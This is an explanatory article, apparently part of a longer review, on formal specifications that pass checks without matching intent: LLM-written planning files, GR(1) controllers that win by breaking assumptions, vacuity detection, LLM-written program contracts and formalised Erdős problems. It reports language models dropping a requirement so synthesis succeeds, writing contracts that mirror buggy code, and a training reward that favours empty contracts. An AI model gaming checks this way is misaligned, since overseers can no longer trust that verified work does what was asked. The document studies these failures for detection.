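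The critic is a likely cause. When the researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13, and eight of the 12 files it had rejected were faithful. In one case the critic flagged a contradiction because a crate was both "clear" and on top of another crate. In that domain, as in the blocks example, "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate.

Vaccarino and colleagues measured this kind of damage in planning, logic and constraint problems. Repair guided by a language model's critique broke 11.8 per cent of the initially correct specifications. Their own system, DRAGO, replaces the critique with fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects in the description with the number in the file and testing whether each goal fact is reachable. It keeps a new version only if the checks find fewer faults. DRAGO broke 1.3 per cent of the initially correct specifications,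 and its accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than the critique-based method's. But fixed checks find only the faults they cover. The goal that omits "B on C" has the right number of blocks and is reachable, so neither of these checks would flag it.

PDDLCoder includes a tool that could catch this kind of mismatch. It gives a language model the English description and the plan, but withholds the PDDL files so that their wording can't influence the verdict. A reader who knows that B should be on C can see that the four-action plan never puts it there. The tool still depends on a language model's judgement, so it may raise false alarms, as Rosa and colleagues' critic did.

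### Two trucks that should have moved together

A repair loop can also remove part of the instruction. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission in which two trucks must drive to their destinations "in parallel", arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. A robotic arm then unloads them. Truck 1 drives from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and truck 2 from (0, 10) to (10, 0), both at one metre per second, with coordinates in metres.

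The language model writes a set of temporal-logic formulas and a task tree, which determines what happens in sequence and what in parallel. The software checks the tree and the formulas for contradictions. A synthesis tool then computes the movements, and if it fails, it reports the reason to the model.

On direct routes, the trucks meet at (5, 5) after about seven seconds, and the tool reports that they have broken the separation rule. In the paper's worked example, the model first sends truck 2 on a 37-metre detour, which misses the deadline. It then finds two 20-metre routes on which the trucks use a shared stretch of road at different times. They still move in parallel, as instructed.

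In other runs, the model responded to the collision report by making one truck wait until the other had arrived. This solves the collision problem, because even on the direct routes the trucks would stay at least about seven metres apart. Synthesis succeeded, so the tool reported no failure and the loop ended. Dai and colleagues counted these runs as failures because the trucks no longer moved in parallel.

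With the numbers above, the deadline should have prevented this. Each direct route is 14.1 metres long, so driving them one after the other takes at least 28 seconds. The paper doesn't explain how such plans passed. Perhaps those missions had no joint deadline, or the model also rewrote the deadline formula, for instance by giving each truck its own 20 seconds.

Silent failures were uncommon in the main experiment, which ran 28 missions five times each with GPT-5. Synthesis succeeded in 128 of the 140 runs, and scripts and manual inspection confirmed that 123 of these fulfilled the original mission. None of the other five involved the trucks, so the one-after-the-other plans must have come from different runs. Replanning after a synthesis failure raised the share of runs that fulfilled the mission from 54 to 88 per cent, even though the feedback sometimes led the model to drop a requirement.

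The formulas printed for the truck mission cover the order of tasks, the deadline, the separation and the arrival, but none requires parallel movement. That requirement appears only in the task tree, which the model can change after a collision report. An added formula could protect it by requiring that at some moment both trucks have started and neither has arrived. The check for contradictions would then reject any tree that runs the trucks in sequence. But the model also writes the formulas and can revise them along with the tree, so the repair loop would have to be prevented from changing this one.

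## Controllers that satisfy a specification without doing the task

The plan for the two trucks fixes every movement in advance. A robot whose gripper may slip, or whose path another robot may block, instead needs a controller that chooses each action in response to what has just happened. Reactive synthesis constructs such a controller automatically from a formula, but it can go wrong even when every clause of the formula looks right.

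### A game with an if-part

Synthesis software treats the problem as a game between the environment, which chooses inputs such as a door closing or a grasp failing, and the system, which responds with the robot's actions. The objective has the form A → G, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions A, the system satisfies the guarantees G. A controller wins if this implication holds whatever the environment does. Without assumptions, many tasks would be unwinnable, because the environment could keep a door shut forever.

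Synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many roboticists therefore use a fragment called GR(1), for which the time grows only with the square of the number of states in the game. In GR(1), A and G may each contain conditions on the start, rules for every step (safety) and conditions that must hold again and again (liveness).

An implication is true whenever its if-part is false, so a controller can also satisfy the specification by making the assumption A false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates this with a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only passage between the rows is in the middle column. The controller's robot starts at the lower right and must visit that corner and the upper left one again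 and again. A second robot starts at the lower left, and the specification assumes that it visits the lower left and upper right corners again and again. Neither robot can enter an occupied cell.

The first robot could wait for the second to pass through the middle, then go through. The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the second robot has gone up, the first moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can't return to its corner, so the assumption is false, the implication is true, and the first robot wins without ever visiting the upper left. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first parks in the middle passage instead, with the same result.

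A → G is too weak because it allows runs in which the robot blocks its neighbour. Strengthening it to "A and G" doesn't work, because the second robot might break the assumption A by itself, so no controller can guarantee both. Adding a guarantee that the first robot leaves the lower left corner again and again doesn't help either, because that guarantee also stops applying once A is false.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness: at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. No LTL formula can express this in general, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. If the second robot never heads for its corner, the run is the same whether the controller would have let it in or cut it off. The synthesis algorithm therefore has to enforce the requirement. Their algorithm does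 this in worst-case time that still grows with the square of the number of states, and in the maze it finds the strategy of waiting. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also synthesises controllers that leave every assumption satisfiable, even where the specification would allow them to block it.

### Replacing the goal with an impossible one

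Engineers can test for this loophole before they build a controller. The test removes the system's starting conditions and safety rules and replaces its goal with "false", which no run can satisfy. If the system can still win from a state the environment can reach, it must be winning by making an assumption false. In the maze, the robot can do this by parking in the other robot's corner. A specification that fails the test is called non-well-separated.

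Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran their version of this analysis on 79 specifications and found that the problem was common. Their software also computes a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, which gives the engineer a place to start.

Failing the test doesn't mean the resulting controller will misbehave. A specification usually has many winning strategies, and the software may happen to choose a good one.

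### Two ways to write "keep trying"

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) studies supervisors, which are controllers that decide what a robot does next and leave the details of each action to other software. A program generated most of the formulas from files that list a robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing and placing, and engineers added the rules of each task. No language model wrote the formulas, but the study is still useful here because it shows what synthesis does with any formula that misses its author's intent.

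At each step the supervisor activates one capability, and the environment then reports that it completed or failed. Since the environment could report failure forever, the specification needs a clause saying, roughly, that if the robot keeps trying to move, a move will eventually succeed. LTL can express this as G F *move* → G F *done*, where *move* is an attempt and *done* is a completed move. GR(1) can't, because each of its liveness clauses must require a single condition on the current and next step to hold infinitely often, so the engineers had to approximate it.

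The first one, which they call Fair-Outcome, is the assumption G F(*move* → X *done*). It looks close to the intent, but the part in brackets is also true at any step where the robot isn't trying to move. In a simulated household task, a robot must take butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table, and it has to log each failed move before trying again:

| Step | Supervisor activates | Report at the next step | *move* → X *done* |
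|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move | Failure | False |
| 2 | Log | Completed | True |
| 3 | Move | Failure | False |
| 4 | Log | Completed | True |

If this continues forever, every move fails and the assumption still holds. No supervisor can guarantee delivery, so slugs reports that the specification is unrealizable. The assumption is too weak, so the whole formula is too strong, and the engineers find out immediately.

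An obvious repair is to add a flag, *pending*, which becomes true when the supervisor attempts a move and stays true until a move completes. The assumption becomes G F(*pending* → X *done*). Logging a failure no longer makes the bracketed part true, because *pending* is still true. The specification is now realizable.

The flag also creates a loophole. Only a completed move can clear it, and a move can complete only if the supervisor attempts one. If the supervisor stops attempting moves after a failure, *pending* stays true forever and *done* never becomes true again. The assumption about the environment can then no longer hold, so the specification no longer requires the supervisor to deliver anything. The supervisor must still follow its safety rules, provided the environment has met its own starting conditions and safety rules.

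The strategies that slugs produced contain this behaviour. In one, the supervisor can enter a loop of three states in which it repeatedly activates the "place item" capability. It never tries to move again, and no transition leads out of the loop. The same strategy contains 12 such traps.

Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying pending actions. The new strategy had the same states and transitions, including the trap, because the extra guarantee lapses together with the goal. A safety rule requiring a retry would remain in force, but the engineers would then have to specify when the supervisor may give up. The study leaves this option for future work.

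The second formulation, System-Goal, needs no liveness assumption. It changes the goal to G F(*finished* ∨ *failure*), where *failure* means that some capability has just failed to complete. The supervisor can't produce failure reports by itself, so it has to finish the task if failures eventually stop, but not if they continue forever. A supervisor that retries a jammed fridge door forever satisfies this formula. So does one whose gripper works every second time, even if a better supervisor could finish the delivery with that gripper. System-Goal is also weaker than what the engineers want, but it gives the supervisor no reason to stop trying.

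### Six comparisons

The team compared the formulations on two versions of a coffee machine, two versions of the household task, a river-crossing puzzle and a quadcopter, which makes six comparisons. Nothing can fail in the simpler coffee machine, so the retry clause makes no difference there. The table shows the other five comparisons. "Usable" means the software produced a controller that passed its final audit.

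| Task | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with flag | System-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine with failures | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Two-river crossing | Unrealizable | Usable | Usable |
| Household task | Unrealizable | Trap | Usable |
| Household task with closed containers | Unrealizable | Trap | Usable |
| Quadcopter | Usable | Trap | Usable |

The two usable results in the Fair-Outcome column have different explanations. The coffee machine can retry immediately, without a logging step in between, so the environment can't satisfy the assumption while failing every attempt. The quadcopter task has the goal "finished or failed". The supervisor can respond to a failure by landing and ending the flight, so the capability that failed never has to succeed.

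The researchers also tried two ways of encoding the capabilities as true-or-false variables. The choice had a large effect on synthesis time but didn't change any verdict in the table. (For the household task with closed containers, most runs with the slower encoding didn't finish within ten hours.)

The synthesis statistics did not show which supervisors had traps. In the household task without containers, their peak memory use was within 6 per cent of the System-Goal versions'. Synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long, but merely declaring the variables in a different order can change synthesis time by much more.

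### What the auditor checks

The traps came to light because the team's software doesn't stop at realizability. An auditor, which is an ordinary graph-search program, explores every state that the strategy can reach and looks for three kinds of fault:

- a violation of the activation protocol, for example an outcome reported for a capability that the supervisor did not activate;
- a deadlock, meaning a state with no way to continue;
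- a trap, meaning a group of states that can repeat for ever and from which no path leads to the goal.

The graph search takes time proportional to the size of the strategy, and the largest strategy in the study had 677 states. For the household task without containers, the auditor found a trap in all 44 strategies made with the flag (22 variable orderings in each of two encodings). The software then blocked their conversion into executable controllers, so no robot ran one.

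The auditor succeeds where the formula failed because it uses the goal without the if-part. It looks for a path to *finished* from every state the strategy can reach, and breaking an assumption doesn't create such a path. The requirement by Majumdar and colleagues is also a condition on possible continuations, but it concerns the environment's assumptions rather than the system's goal.

The auditor checks only that a path to the goal exists. A supervisor that repeats an action until it succeeds passes the audit, even if the action never succeeds on a real robot. The audit also depends on the goal the engineer supplied. If *finished* became true with the butter on the wrong table, the strategy would pass.

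Well-separation is less closely tied to what the controller does. The specifications with the flag also failed that test for the coffee machine and the river crossing, although the strategies slugs chose there had no traps. In the household task, even the System-Goal specifications failed it, because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The test removes the supervisor's rule against grabbing an item while carrying another, so the robot can pick up a second item and make the assumption false, which the real supervisor can't do. When the researchers rewrote the assumption to refer to the next state instead of the current one, this failure disappeared and the strategies stayed exactly the same. The failure caused by the flag remained.

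The test can also be slow. It reached its 12-hour limit without a result on one handwritten specification for the household task with containers. An audit is quicker but covers only one strategy. For the simpler coffee machine, slugs produced two different strategies from the same specification, depending on the order of the declarations. A new strategy therefore needs a new audit even if no formula has changed.

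The team flew a quadcopter more than a dozen times with audited System-Goal supervisors, tasking it to pass through four gates and return home. In several flights, the external tracking system briefly lost the drone's position and the onboard software aborted the trajectory. Each time, the supervisor logged the failure, landed the drone and disarmed it, as the audited strategy required. An aborted flight satisfies the goal "finished or failed", so a clean audit is no evidence that missions will succeed. The team didn't systematically record outcomes for each configuration, so a success rate can't be calculated from these flights.

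### Rules about requests that never come

A model checker can also pass a system that satisfies its specification only through a loophole, although it examines a finished system and so can't steer it towards one. For example, the rule G(*request* → F *answer*) holds in any system that never sends a request. If an engineer forgets to connect the request line in the model, the checker reports that the rule holds, and the part of the system that answers requests goes unchecked.

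Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory wrote in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes the figure, along with their observation that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from the laboratory's experience, not a controlled count, and is not evidence about formulas from today's language models.

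Vacuity detection uses the same device as the well-separation test, replacing part of the formula with something impossible. For the request rule, it works as follows:

1. The checker confirms that the system satisfies G(*request* → F *answer*).
2. The software replaces *answer* with "false". Since F false can never hold, the formula becomes G ¬*request*.
3. The checker runs again. If the system satisfies the new formula too, it never sends a request, and the original pass was vacuous.

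The software can also replace *request* with "true", which gives G F *answer*. A system that sends answers on a timer satisfies this version, so it also satisfies the original rule, but for a reason unrelated to requests. This may or may not be a fault. In both cases the system satisfies a stricter formula than the one the engineer wrote. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that engineers could strengthen without making them fail.

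The delivery robot's vacuity test also made such replacements, but it checked only a single run, whereas a model checker covers all runs of a system. In the maze, every run of the synthesised slugs strategy breaks the assumption, so the formula stays true when the robot's goal is replaced with "false", and the test reports a vacuous pass. The test can miss a trap that the supervisor enters on only some runs, because one run that keeps the assumptions and reaches the goal is enough to make the formula false after the replacement.

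### What the check costs

If a subformula occurs only once, replacing it with "true" and with "false" is enough to test whether it matters. Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *LASA*, restate the theorem behind this, which is that the subformula makes no difference exactly when the verdict is the same with either replacement. Each subformula therefore needs one more model-checking run after a successful first check, which adds up for long formulas and large designs. For this reason, Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, call vacuity detection effective but relatively computationally demanding. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) proposes a narrower definition of vacuity, based on the model checker's justification for its verdict, which makes detection simpler.

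Subformulas that occur several times are harder because even the definition of irrelevance becomes uncertain. In a system with a single state that repeats forever, any statement about the system that is true now is also true in the next state. The rule "if *p* is true now, it is true in the next state" therefore holds whichever such statement replaces *p*, and *p* counts as irrelevant. If the system gains an unrelated clock bit that flips at every step, replacing *p* with the clock bit makes the rule false, so *p* counts as relevant although nothing about *p* has changed.

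*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* defines vacuity so that such additions don't affect it. For LTL, checking for vacuity under this definition is in the same complexity class as model checking. For CTL, a logic that can also describe possible continuations, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time.

Some faults are visible without any system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that if a specification can be mutated into a simpler equivalent one, every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from a survey of people with a working knowledge of temporal logic. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds.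 With *fast* for a speed above 100, one participant wrote:

F[0,30](*fast* → G[0,20] *fast*)

This formula is true of every possible drive. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its if-part is false. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the implication is true at the start because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the intended requirement.

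Dokhanchi and colleagues built software that detects such formulas, as well as contradictions and redundant clauses, before testing begins. It can also check test runs for vacuous passes. They state that it finds only some specification errors.

### Relevant parts and a wrong meaning

Language models have made these checks more relevant to hardware verification. Ankireddy and colleagues write that methods based on language models often produce vacuous assertions for chip designs, but give no rate. None of the 11 earlier methods in their comparison checked for vacuity. Their system, which uses GPT-4o, discards vacuous properties and generates more until the assertions cover enough of the design. It found five bugs in a deliberately faulty chip design from a 2024 competition.

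Coverage measures how much of the design the assertions exercise. An assertion can exercise a circuit thoroughly and still require the wrong behaviour. A vacuity test can also miss this error, as with the delivery formula that had the wrong desk.

The aerospace formula that used "eventually" instead of "in the next cycle" can also pass the vacuity test. It was equivalent to G(*command* → F *adjust*), where *command* is a waypoint command and *adjust* is a change of heading. Suppose a craft receives one command, starts adjusting an hour later, and makes no further adjustments after reaching its new heading. This behaviour satisfies the formula. Replacing *adjust* with "false" gives G ¬*command*, which fails because there was a command. Replacing *command* with "true" gives G F *adjust*, which fails because the adjustments stop. Both parts of the formula affect the result, so the vacuity test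 finds no problem despite the hour's delay.

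## Verified programs and proved theorems with a wrong formal statement

A robot controller may run indefinitely, so its specification describes sequences of states. Most other programs take an input, return an output and stop, and their specification is usually a contract with two parts. The precondition specifies which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct for each of them. A verifier tries to prove that for every input that meets the precondition, the program's output meets the postcondition. Similarly, a proof assistant checks that a mathematical proof establishes a theorem exactly as stated in a formal language. Neither tool checks the contract or the theorem against the English text it is meant to express.

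### Errors in preconditions and postconditions

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, explain contracts with a search program. Given a sorted list and a number k, the program must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k isn't there. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the right answer is 1. The contract can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example | Consequence |
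|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Bans lists with repeated numbers | A verified program may return anything for the list above |
| Precondition too broad | Allows unsorted lists | A correct program that relies on the sorting fails verification |
| Postcondition too loose | Accepts any position of k | A program that returns 3 passes |
| Postcondition too tight | Never accepts −1 | A correct program fails verification |

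The contract as a whole is too weak in the first and third rows and too strong in the other two. A precondition is an assumption about the input, so narrowing it weakens the contract, just as a stronger assumption about the doors weakened the robot's specification earlier.

### "Not both even" in place of "no common factor"

One task in *Verus-SpecGym* comes from the programming-contest website Codeforces. The program receives two whole numbers, l and r, whose difference is odd. It must divide all the numbers from l to r into pairs so that the greatest common divisor of each pair is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, wrote a postcondition that checks that the number of pairs is correct and that no number appears twice. But instead of checking the greatest common divisor, it checks only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct pair meets this condition, but so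 do 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

There are three ways to pair the numbers from 3 to 6:

| Pairs | Greatest common divisors | Intended contract | Produced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (5, 6) | 1 and 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| (3, 5) and (4, 6) | 1 and 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| (3, 6) and (4, 5) | 3 and 1 | Rejects | Accepts |

Suppose a program pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. The numbers in each pair add up to l + r, which is odd, so exactly one of them is even. The program therefore meets the produced contract for every permitted input, and a verifier could prove it. It also gives correct answers for the ranges 1 to 2, 1 to 4 and 1 to 6, but for 1 to 8 it pairs 3 with 6, which share the factor 3. A developer who tried only the first three ranges and then ran the verifier would have no reason to doubt the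 program.

In another task, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function that compares two rectangles by this ratio but never used it in the postcondition, much as the KeyCorridor reward machine never used its test for the goal. For one list of sticks, the contract accepted a 9-by-15 rectangle, with a ratio of about 17.1, although the sticks could also form a 1-by-1 square, with a ratio of 16.

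### Testing contracts with wrong answers

The full benchmark has 581 tasks for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Agarwal and colleagues convert each contract into code that runs on concrete examples, so they need no expert-written contract for comparison. A good test needs invalid inputs and wrong outputs as well as correct ones, and Codeforces has many of them. Contestants there try to break one another's programs with difficult inputs, called hacks. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output is a realistic wrong answer that the contract should reject.

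Each model had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote contracts that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, often failing because their contracts didn't compile. The developers of the top three models have since released stronger ones, so current scores are probably higher.

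If the tests had contained only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77 per cent instead of 58. For nearly a fifth of the tasks, its contract accepted everything it should have but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of the failures, because when Agarwal and colleagues asked the model for an ordinary Python program for 187 tasks where its contract was faulty, it solved 153. It was also a poor judge of its own contracts, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

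Passing the tests doesn't prove that a contract is right, since a finite set of examples can miss an error. The pairing contract would have passed if no contestant had paired 3 with 6.

### Errors in the reference specifications

Some benchmarks instead compare each generated specification with a reference specification written by a person. One is CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems for Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems and machine-checkable proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER by having agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 attempt every problem and report any faults. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

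The table shows the types of error. Five specifications had two types each, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Error | Number | Explanation or example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The midrange in place of the median |
| "And" in place of "if-then" | 15 | No output is acceptable for an invalid input |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Lean groups the conditions in an unintended way |
| Missing requirement | 8 | The text asks for an order that the formula omits |
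| Range of inputs too wide | 7 | The formula demands a list of negative length |
| Missing special case | 4 | The formula has no clause for an empty list |
| Arithmetic on natural numbers | 4 | In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers |
| Reading past the end of a list | 4 | Lean supplies a default value |
| Other | 10 | A condition that is trivially true |

Missing brackets can change what a specification requires. Suppose a program should return n correct numbers. The author means "the list has n entries, and if i is a valid position, entry i is correct". Without brackets, Lean parses this as "if the list has n entries and i is a valid position, then entry i is correct". A program that always returns one entry too many then satisfies the specification, whatever the entries are.

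The agents could still prove programs correct against many of the faulty specifications. Claude did so for 34 of the 81 affected problems (the 80 above and one with a faulty auxiliary function). It succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems whose type of error usually weakens a specification, but on only 21 of the other 64. Attempting a proof therefore finds specifications that are too strong more reliably than ones that are too weak. Comparing two specifications revealed most of the errors, including many that the proof attempts had not revealed.

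CLEVER accepts a generated specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to the reference specification. Claude produced such a proof for 67 problems, but the agents judged at least one of its specifications defensible for 159. The gap was mainly due to faulty references, though for 13 problems the reference and Claude's version were both reasonable readings of the text. An equivalence proof also doesn't guarantee that two specifications mean the same thing, because CLEVER's theorem counts any two that no program can satisfy as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences.

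### Contracts for programs that are already wrong

Developers often want a contract for existing code because they suspect a bug in it, so the model writing the contract sees both the requirement and a program that may violate it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested models in this situation with 903 C programs that had given wrong answers in programming contests. Each model received the English requirement and the program, with no warning that the program was faulty. Since the program doesn't meet the requirement, verifying it against a faithful contract should fail.

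| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful contract, verification fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful contract, verification fails anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Contract follows the program's error and passes | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Contract is too weak and passes | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

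Each model wrote a faithful contract for only about a quarter of the programs. The dangerous cases are in the third and fourth rows, where the verifier approves a program known to be wrong. This happened in 185 of 2,709 attempts, and in 111 of the 185 the contract described what the faulty program did instead of what was required. The classification is approximate, since it relies on test runs and agreed only moderately with human judgement. The models also ran with their reasoning modes switched off, which may have lowered the scores.

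One of the study's correct programs shows how a contract can repeat the code instead of stating the requirement. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows one layer at a time, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. Given the requirement as well, the model wrote a postcondition that described the growth layer by layer, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. If the program had returned 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, the verifier would have accepted a copied postcondition just as easily.

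Across 500 correct programs and three models, contracts written from code alone passed verification 341 times, compared with 277 when the models also had the requirement. A team that chose the method with more successful verifications would therefore leave out the requirement, the only input that could reveal a bug.

### Rewarding a model for contracts that verify

The same problem arises when a model learns to write contracts by reinforcement learning. The contract "ensures true" accepts every output, so it is easy to verify but gives no information about what the program does. *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecRL, a reward that discourages this shortcut. The models add contracts to existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The method assumes that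 each program is correct, so the ideal contract allows exactly what the program does.

The reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the model's answer contains a usable Dafny file
- 0.15 if the file compiles
- 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the contract
- up to 0.50 for the share of known wrong outputs that the contract rejects

With these four parts alone, an empty contract scores 0.50, while an informative contract that the verifier can't prove scores 0.20. The training method samples eight answers for each program and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If one answer is empty and the other seven are informative but unproved, the average is about 0.24, so training favours the empty one. Once all eight answers are empty, they score the same, so the group provides no training signal towards a better contract.

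Huang and colleagues describe a risk that the model will drift towards empty contracts, so they give no reward for contracts such as "ensures true" or "requires false", which accepts no inputs. They also give no reward if the model changes the program or adds an "assume" statement, which tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof. They don't report a training run without the penalty.

The penalty covers only blatant cases. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list of natural numbers, or −1 if the list is empty. The postcondition "the result is at least −1" is true but almost useless. It isn't literally empty, so it would probably escape the penalty and earn 0.50. The last part of the reward is higher for contracts that reject more wrong outputs. The researchers' example has four such outputs, including 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. A contract that covers only non-empty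 lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every entry rejects one of the four and earns 0.625. A contract that also requires the result to be in the list, and to be −1 if the list is empty, rejects all four and earns 1.

Training needed both the reward for verification and the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. Without the second reward, the share of wrong outputs rejected by a 1.5-billion-parameter model's contracts fell from 22.2 to 19.1 per cent. Without the reward for verification, the model learned to write contracts that rejected more wrong outputs (29.4 per cent) but passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning.

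### Erdős problem 124

In mathematics, a formal statement can be faithful to a text that is itself wrong. Paul Erdős posed many problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* dates the site to around May 2023. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. In November 2025, Alexeev gave the Lean statement of problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it.

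The problem uses several different whole numbers, each at least 3, as bases. They must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In the version that Aristotle proved, the powers include d⁰ = 1, so each base supplies a 1.

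These 1s make the problem easy. Suppose we add the powers to the collection in increasing order, starting with the 1s, and x is the next power to be added. For each base d, the powers below x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the first power of d that is at least x. This sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the smaller powers together add up to at least x − 1. If they can already form every whole number up to their total, adding x leaves no gap. The 1s alone can form every whole number up to their total, so by induction every positive whole number is such a sum.

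The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It excludes small powers, including the 1s, so the argument above cannot start. It also requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. This version needs that condition because, without the 1s, even bases would produce only even sums.

Lean users discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard immediately asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom replied that it correctly formalised a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. Erdős had published the easy version in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The restrictions that made the problem hard were already missing from Erdős's text, so the Lean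 translation didn't remove them.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind repository that held the statement, reports a different fault in the translation, an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended. Like a narrower precondition, an extra hypothesis normally weakens a theorem, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so the same proof works without it. Comparing the Lean statement with Erdős's 1997 text could have revealed this harmless fault, but not the missing restrictions, which appear only in the 1996 paper.

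### Where misstatements come from

The *Formal Conjectures* repository contains 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misstatements and sorted them by cause:

| Where the fault lies | Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Meaning of a Lean term | 103 | "Every coefficient is odd" also covers the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
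| Translation | Misrepresentation of the text | 140 | A hypothesis in the text is missing from the formula |
| Text leaves something out | Unstated convention | 23 | The text means only sufficiently large numbers |
| Text is wrong | Error in reporting | 15 | "At most" becomes "equal to" in a later paper |
| Text is wrong | Mathematical error | 1 | The problem as published isn't the one its author meant |

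Translation accounts for 252 of the 291, or 87 per cent. But errors in the source may be harder to notice, because a reviewer who compares the formula with the text will find that they match. The polynomial example is a translation error that makes a condition impossible to meet. The coefficients above a polynomial's degree are all zero, and zero is even, so no polynomial has only odd coefficients if these are counted. A theorem about every such polynomial would be vacuously true, and a claim that one exists would be false.

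Formalising a problem can also improve its informal statement. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to state it in Lean showed that it needed more conditions, for instance that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. The informal statement now includes them.

### How hard a statement is to prove

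A formal statement that claims too much is often false, so a prover may find a counterexample, while one that claims too little may have a surprisingly short proof. The repository's maintainers look for both signs by regularly having AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, try to prove and disprove the statements. When they inspect its successes, they mostly find misstatements. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a system built around AlphaProof solved nine Erdős problems and found several misstatements in the literature.

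These signs miss many errors. In an audit of 100 statements from the repository, all solved problems or supporting results, the maintainers found 14 unfaithful ones. Four were impossible to prove as written. Three claimed less than the source, and at most two of those had a trivial proof. The other seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were at least as hard to prove, so their difficulty gave no hint of the error.

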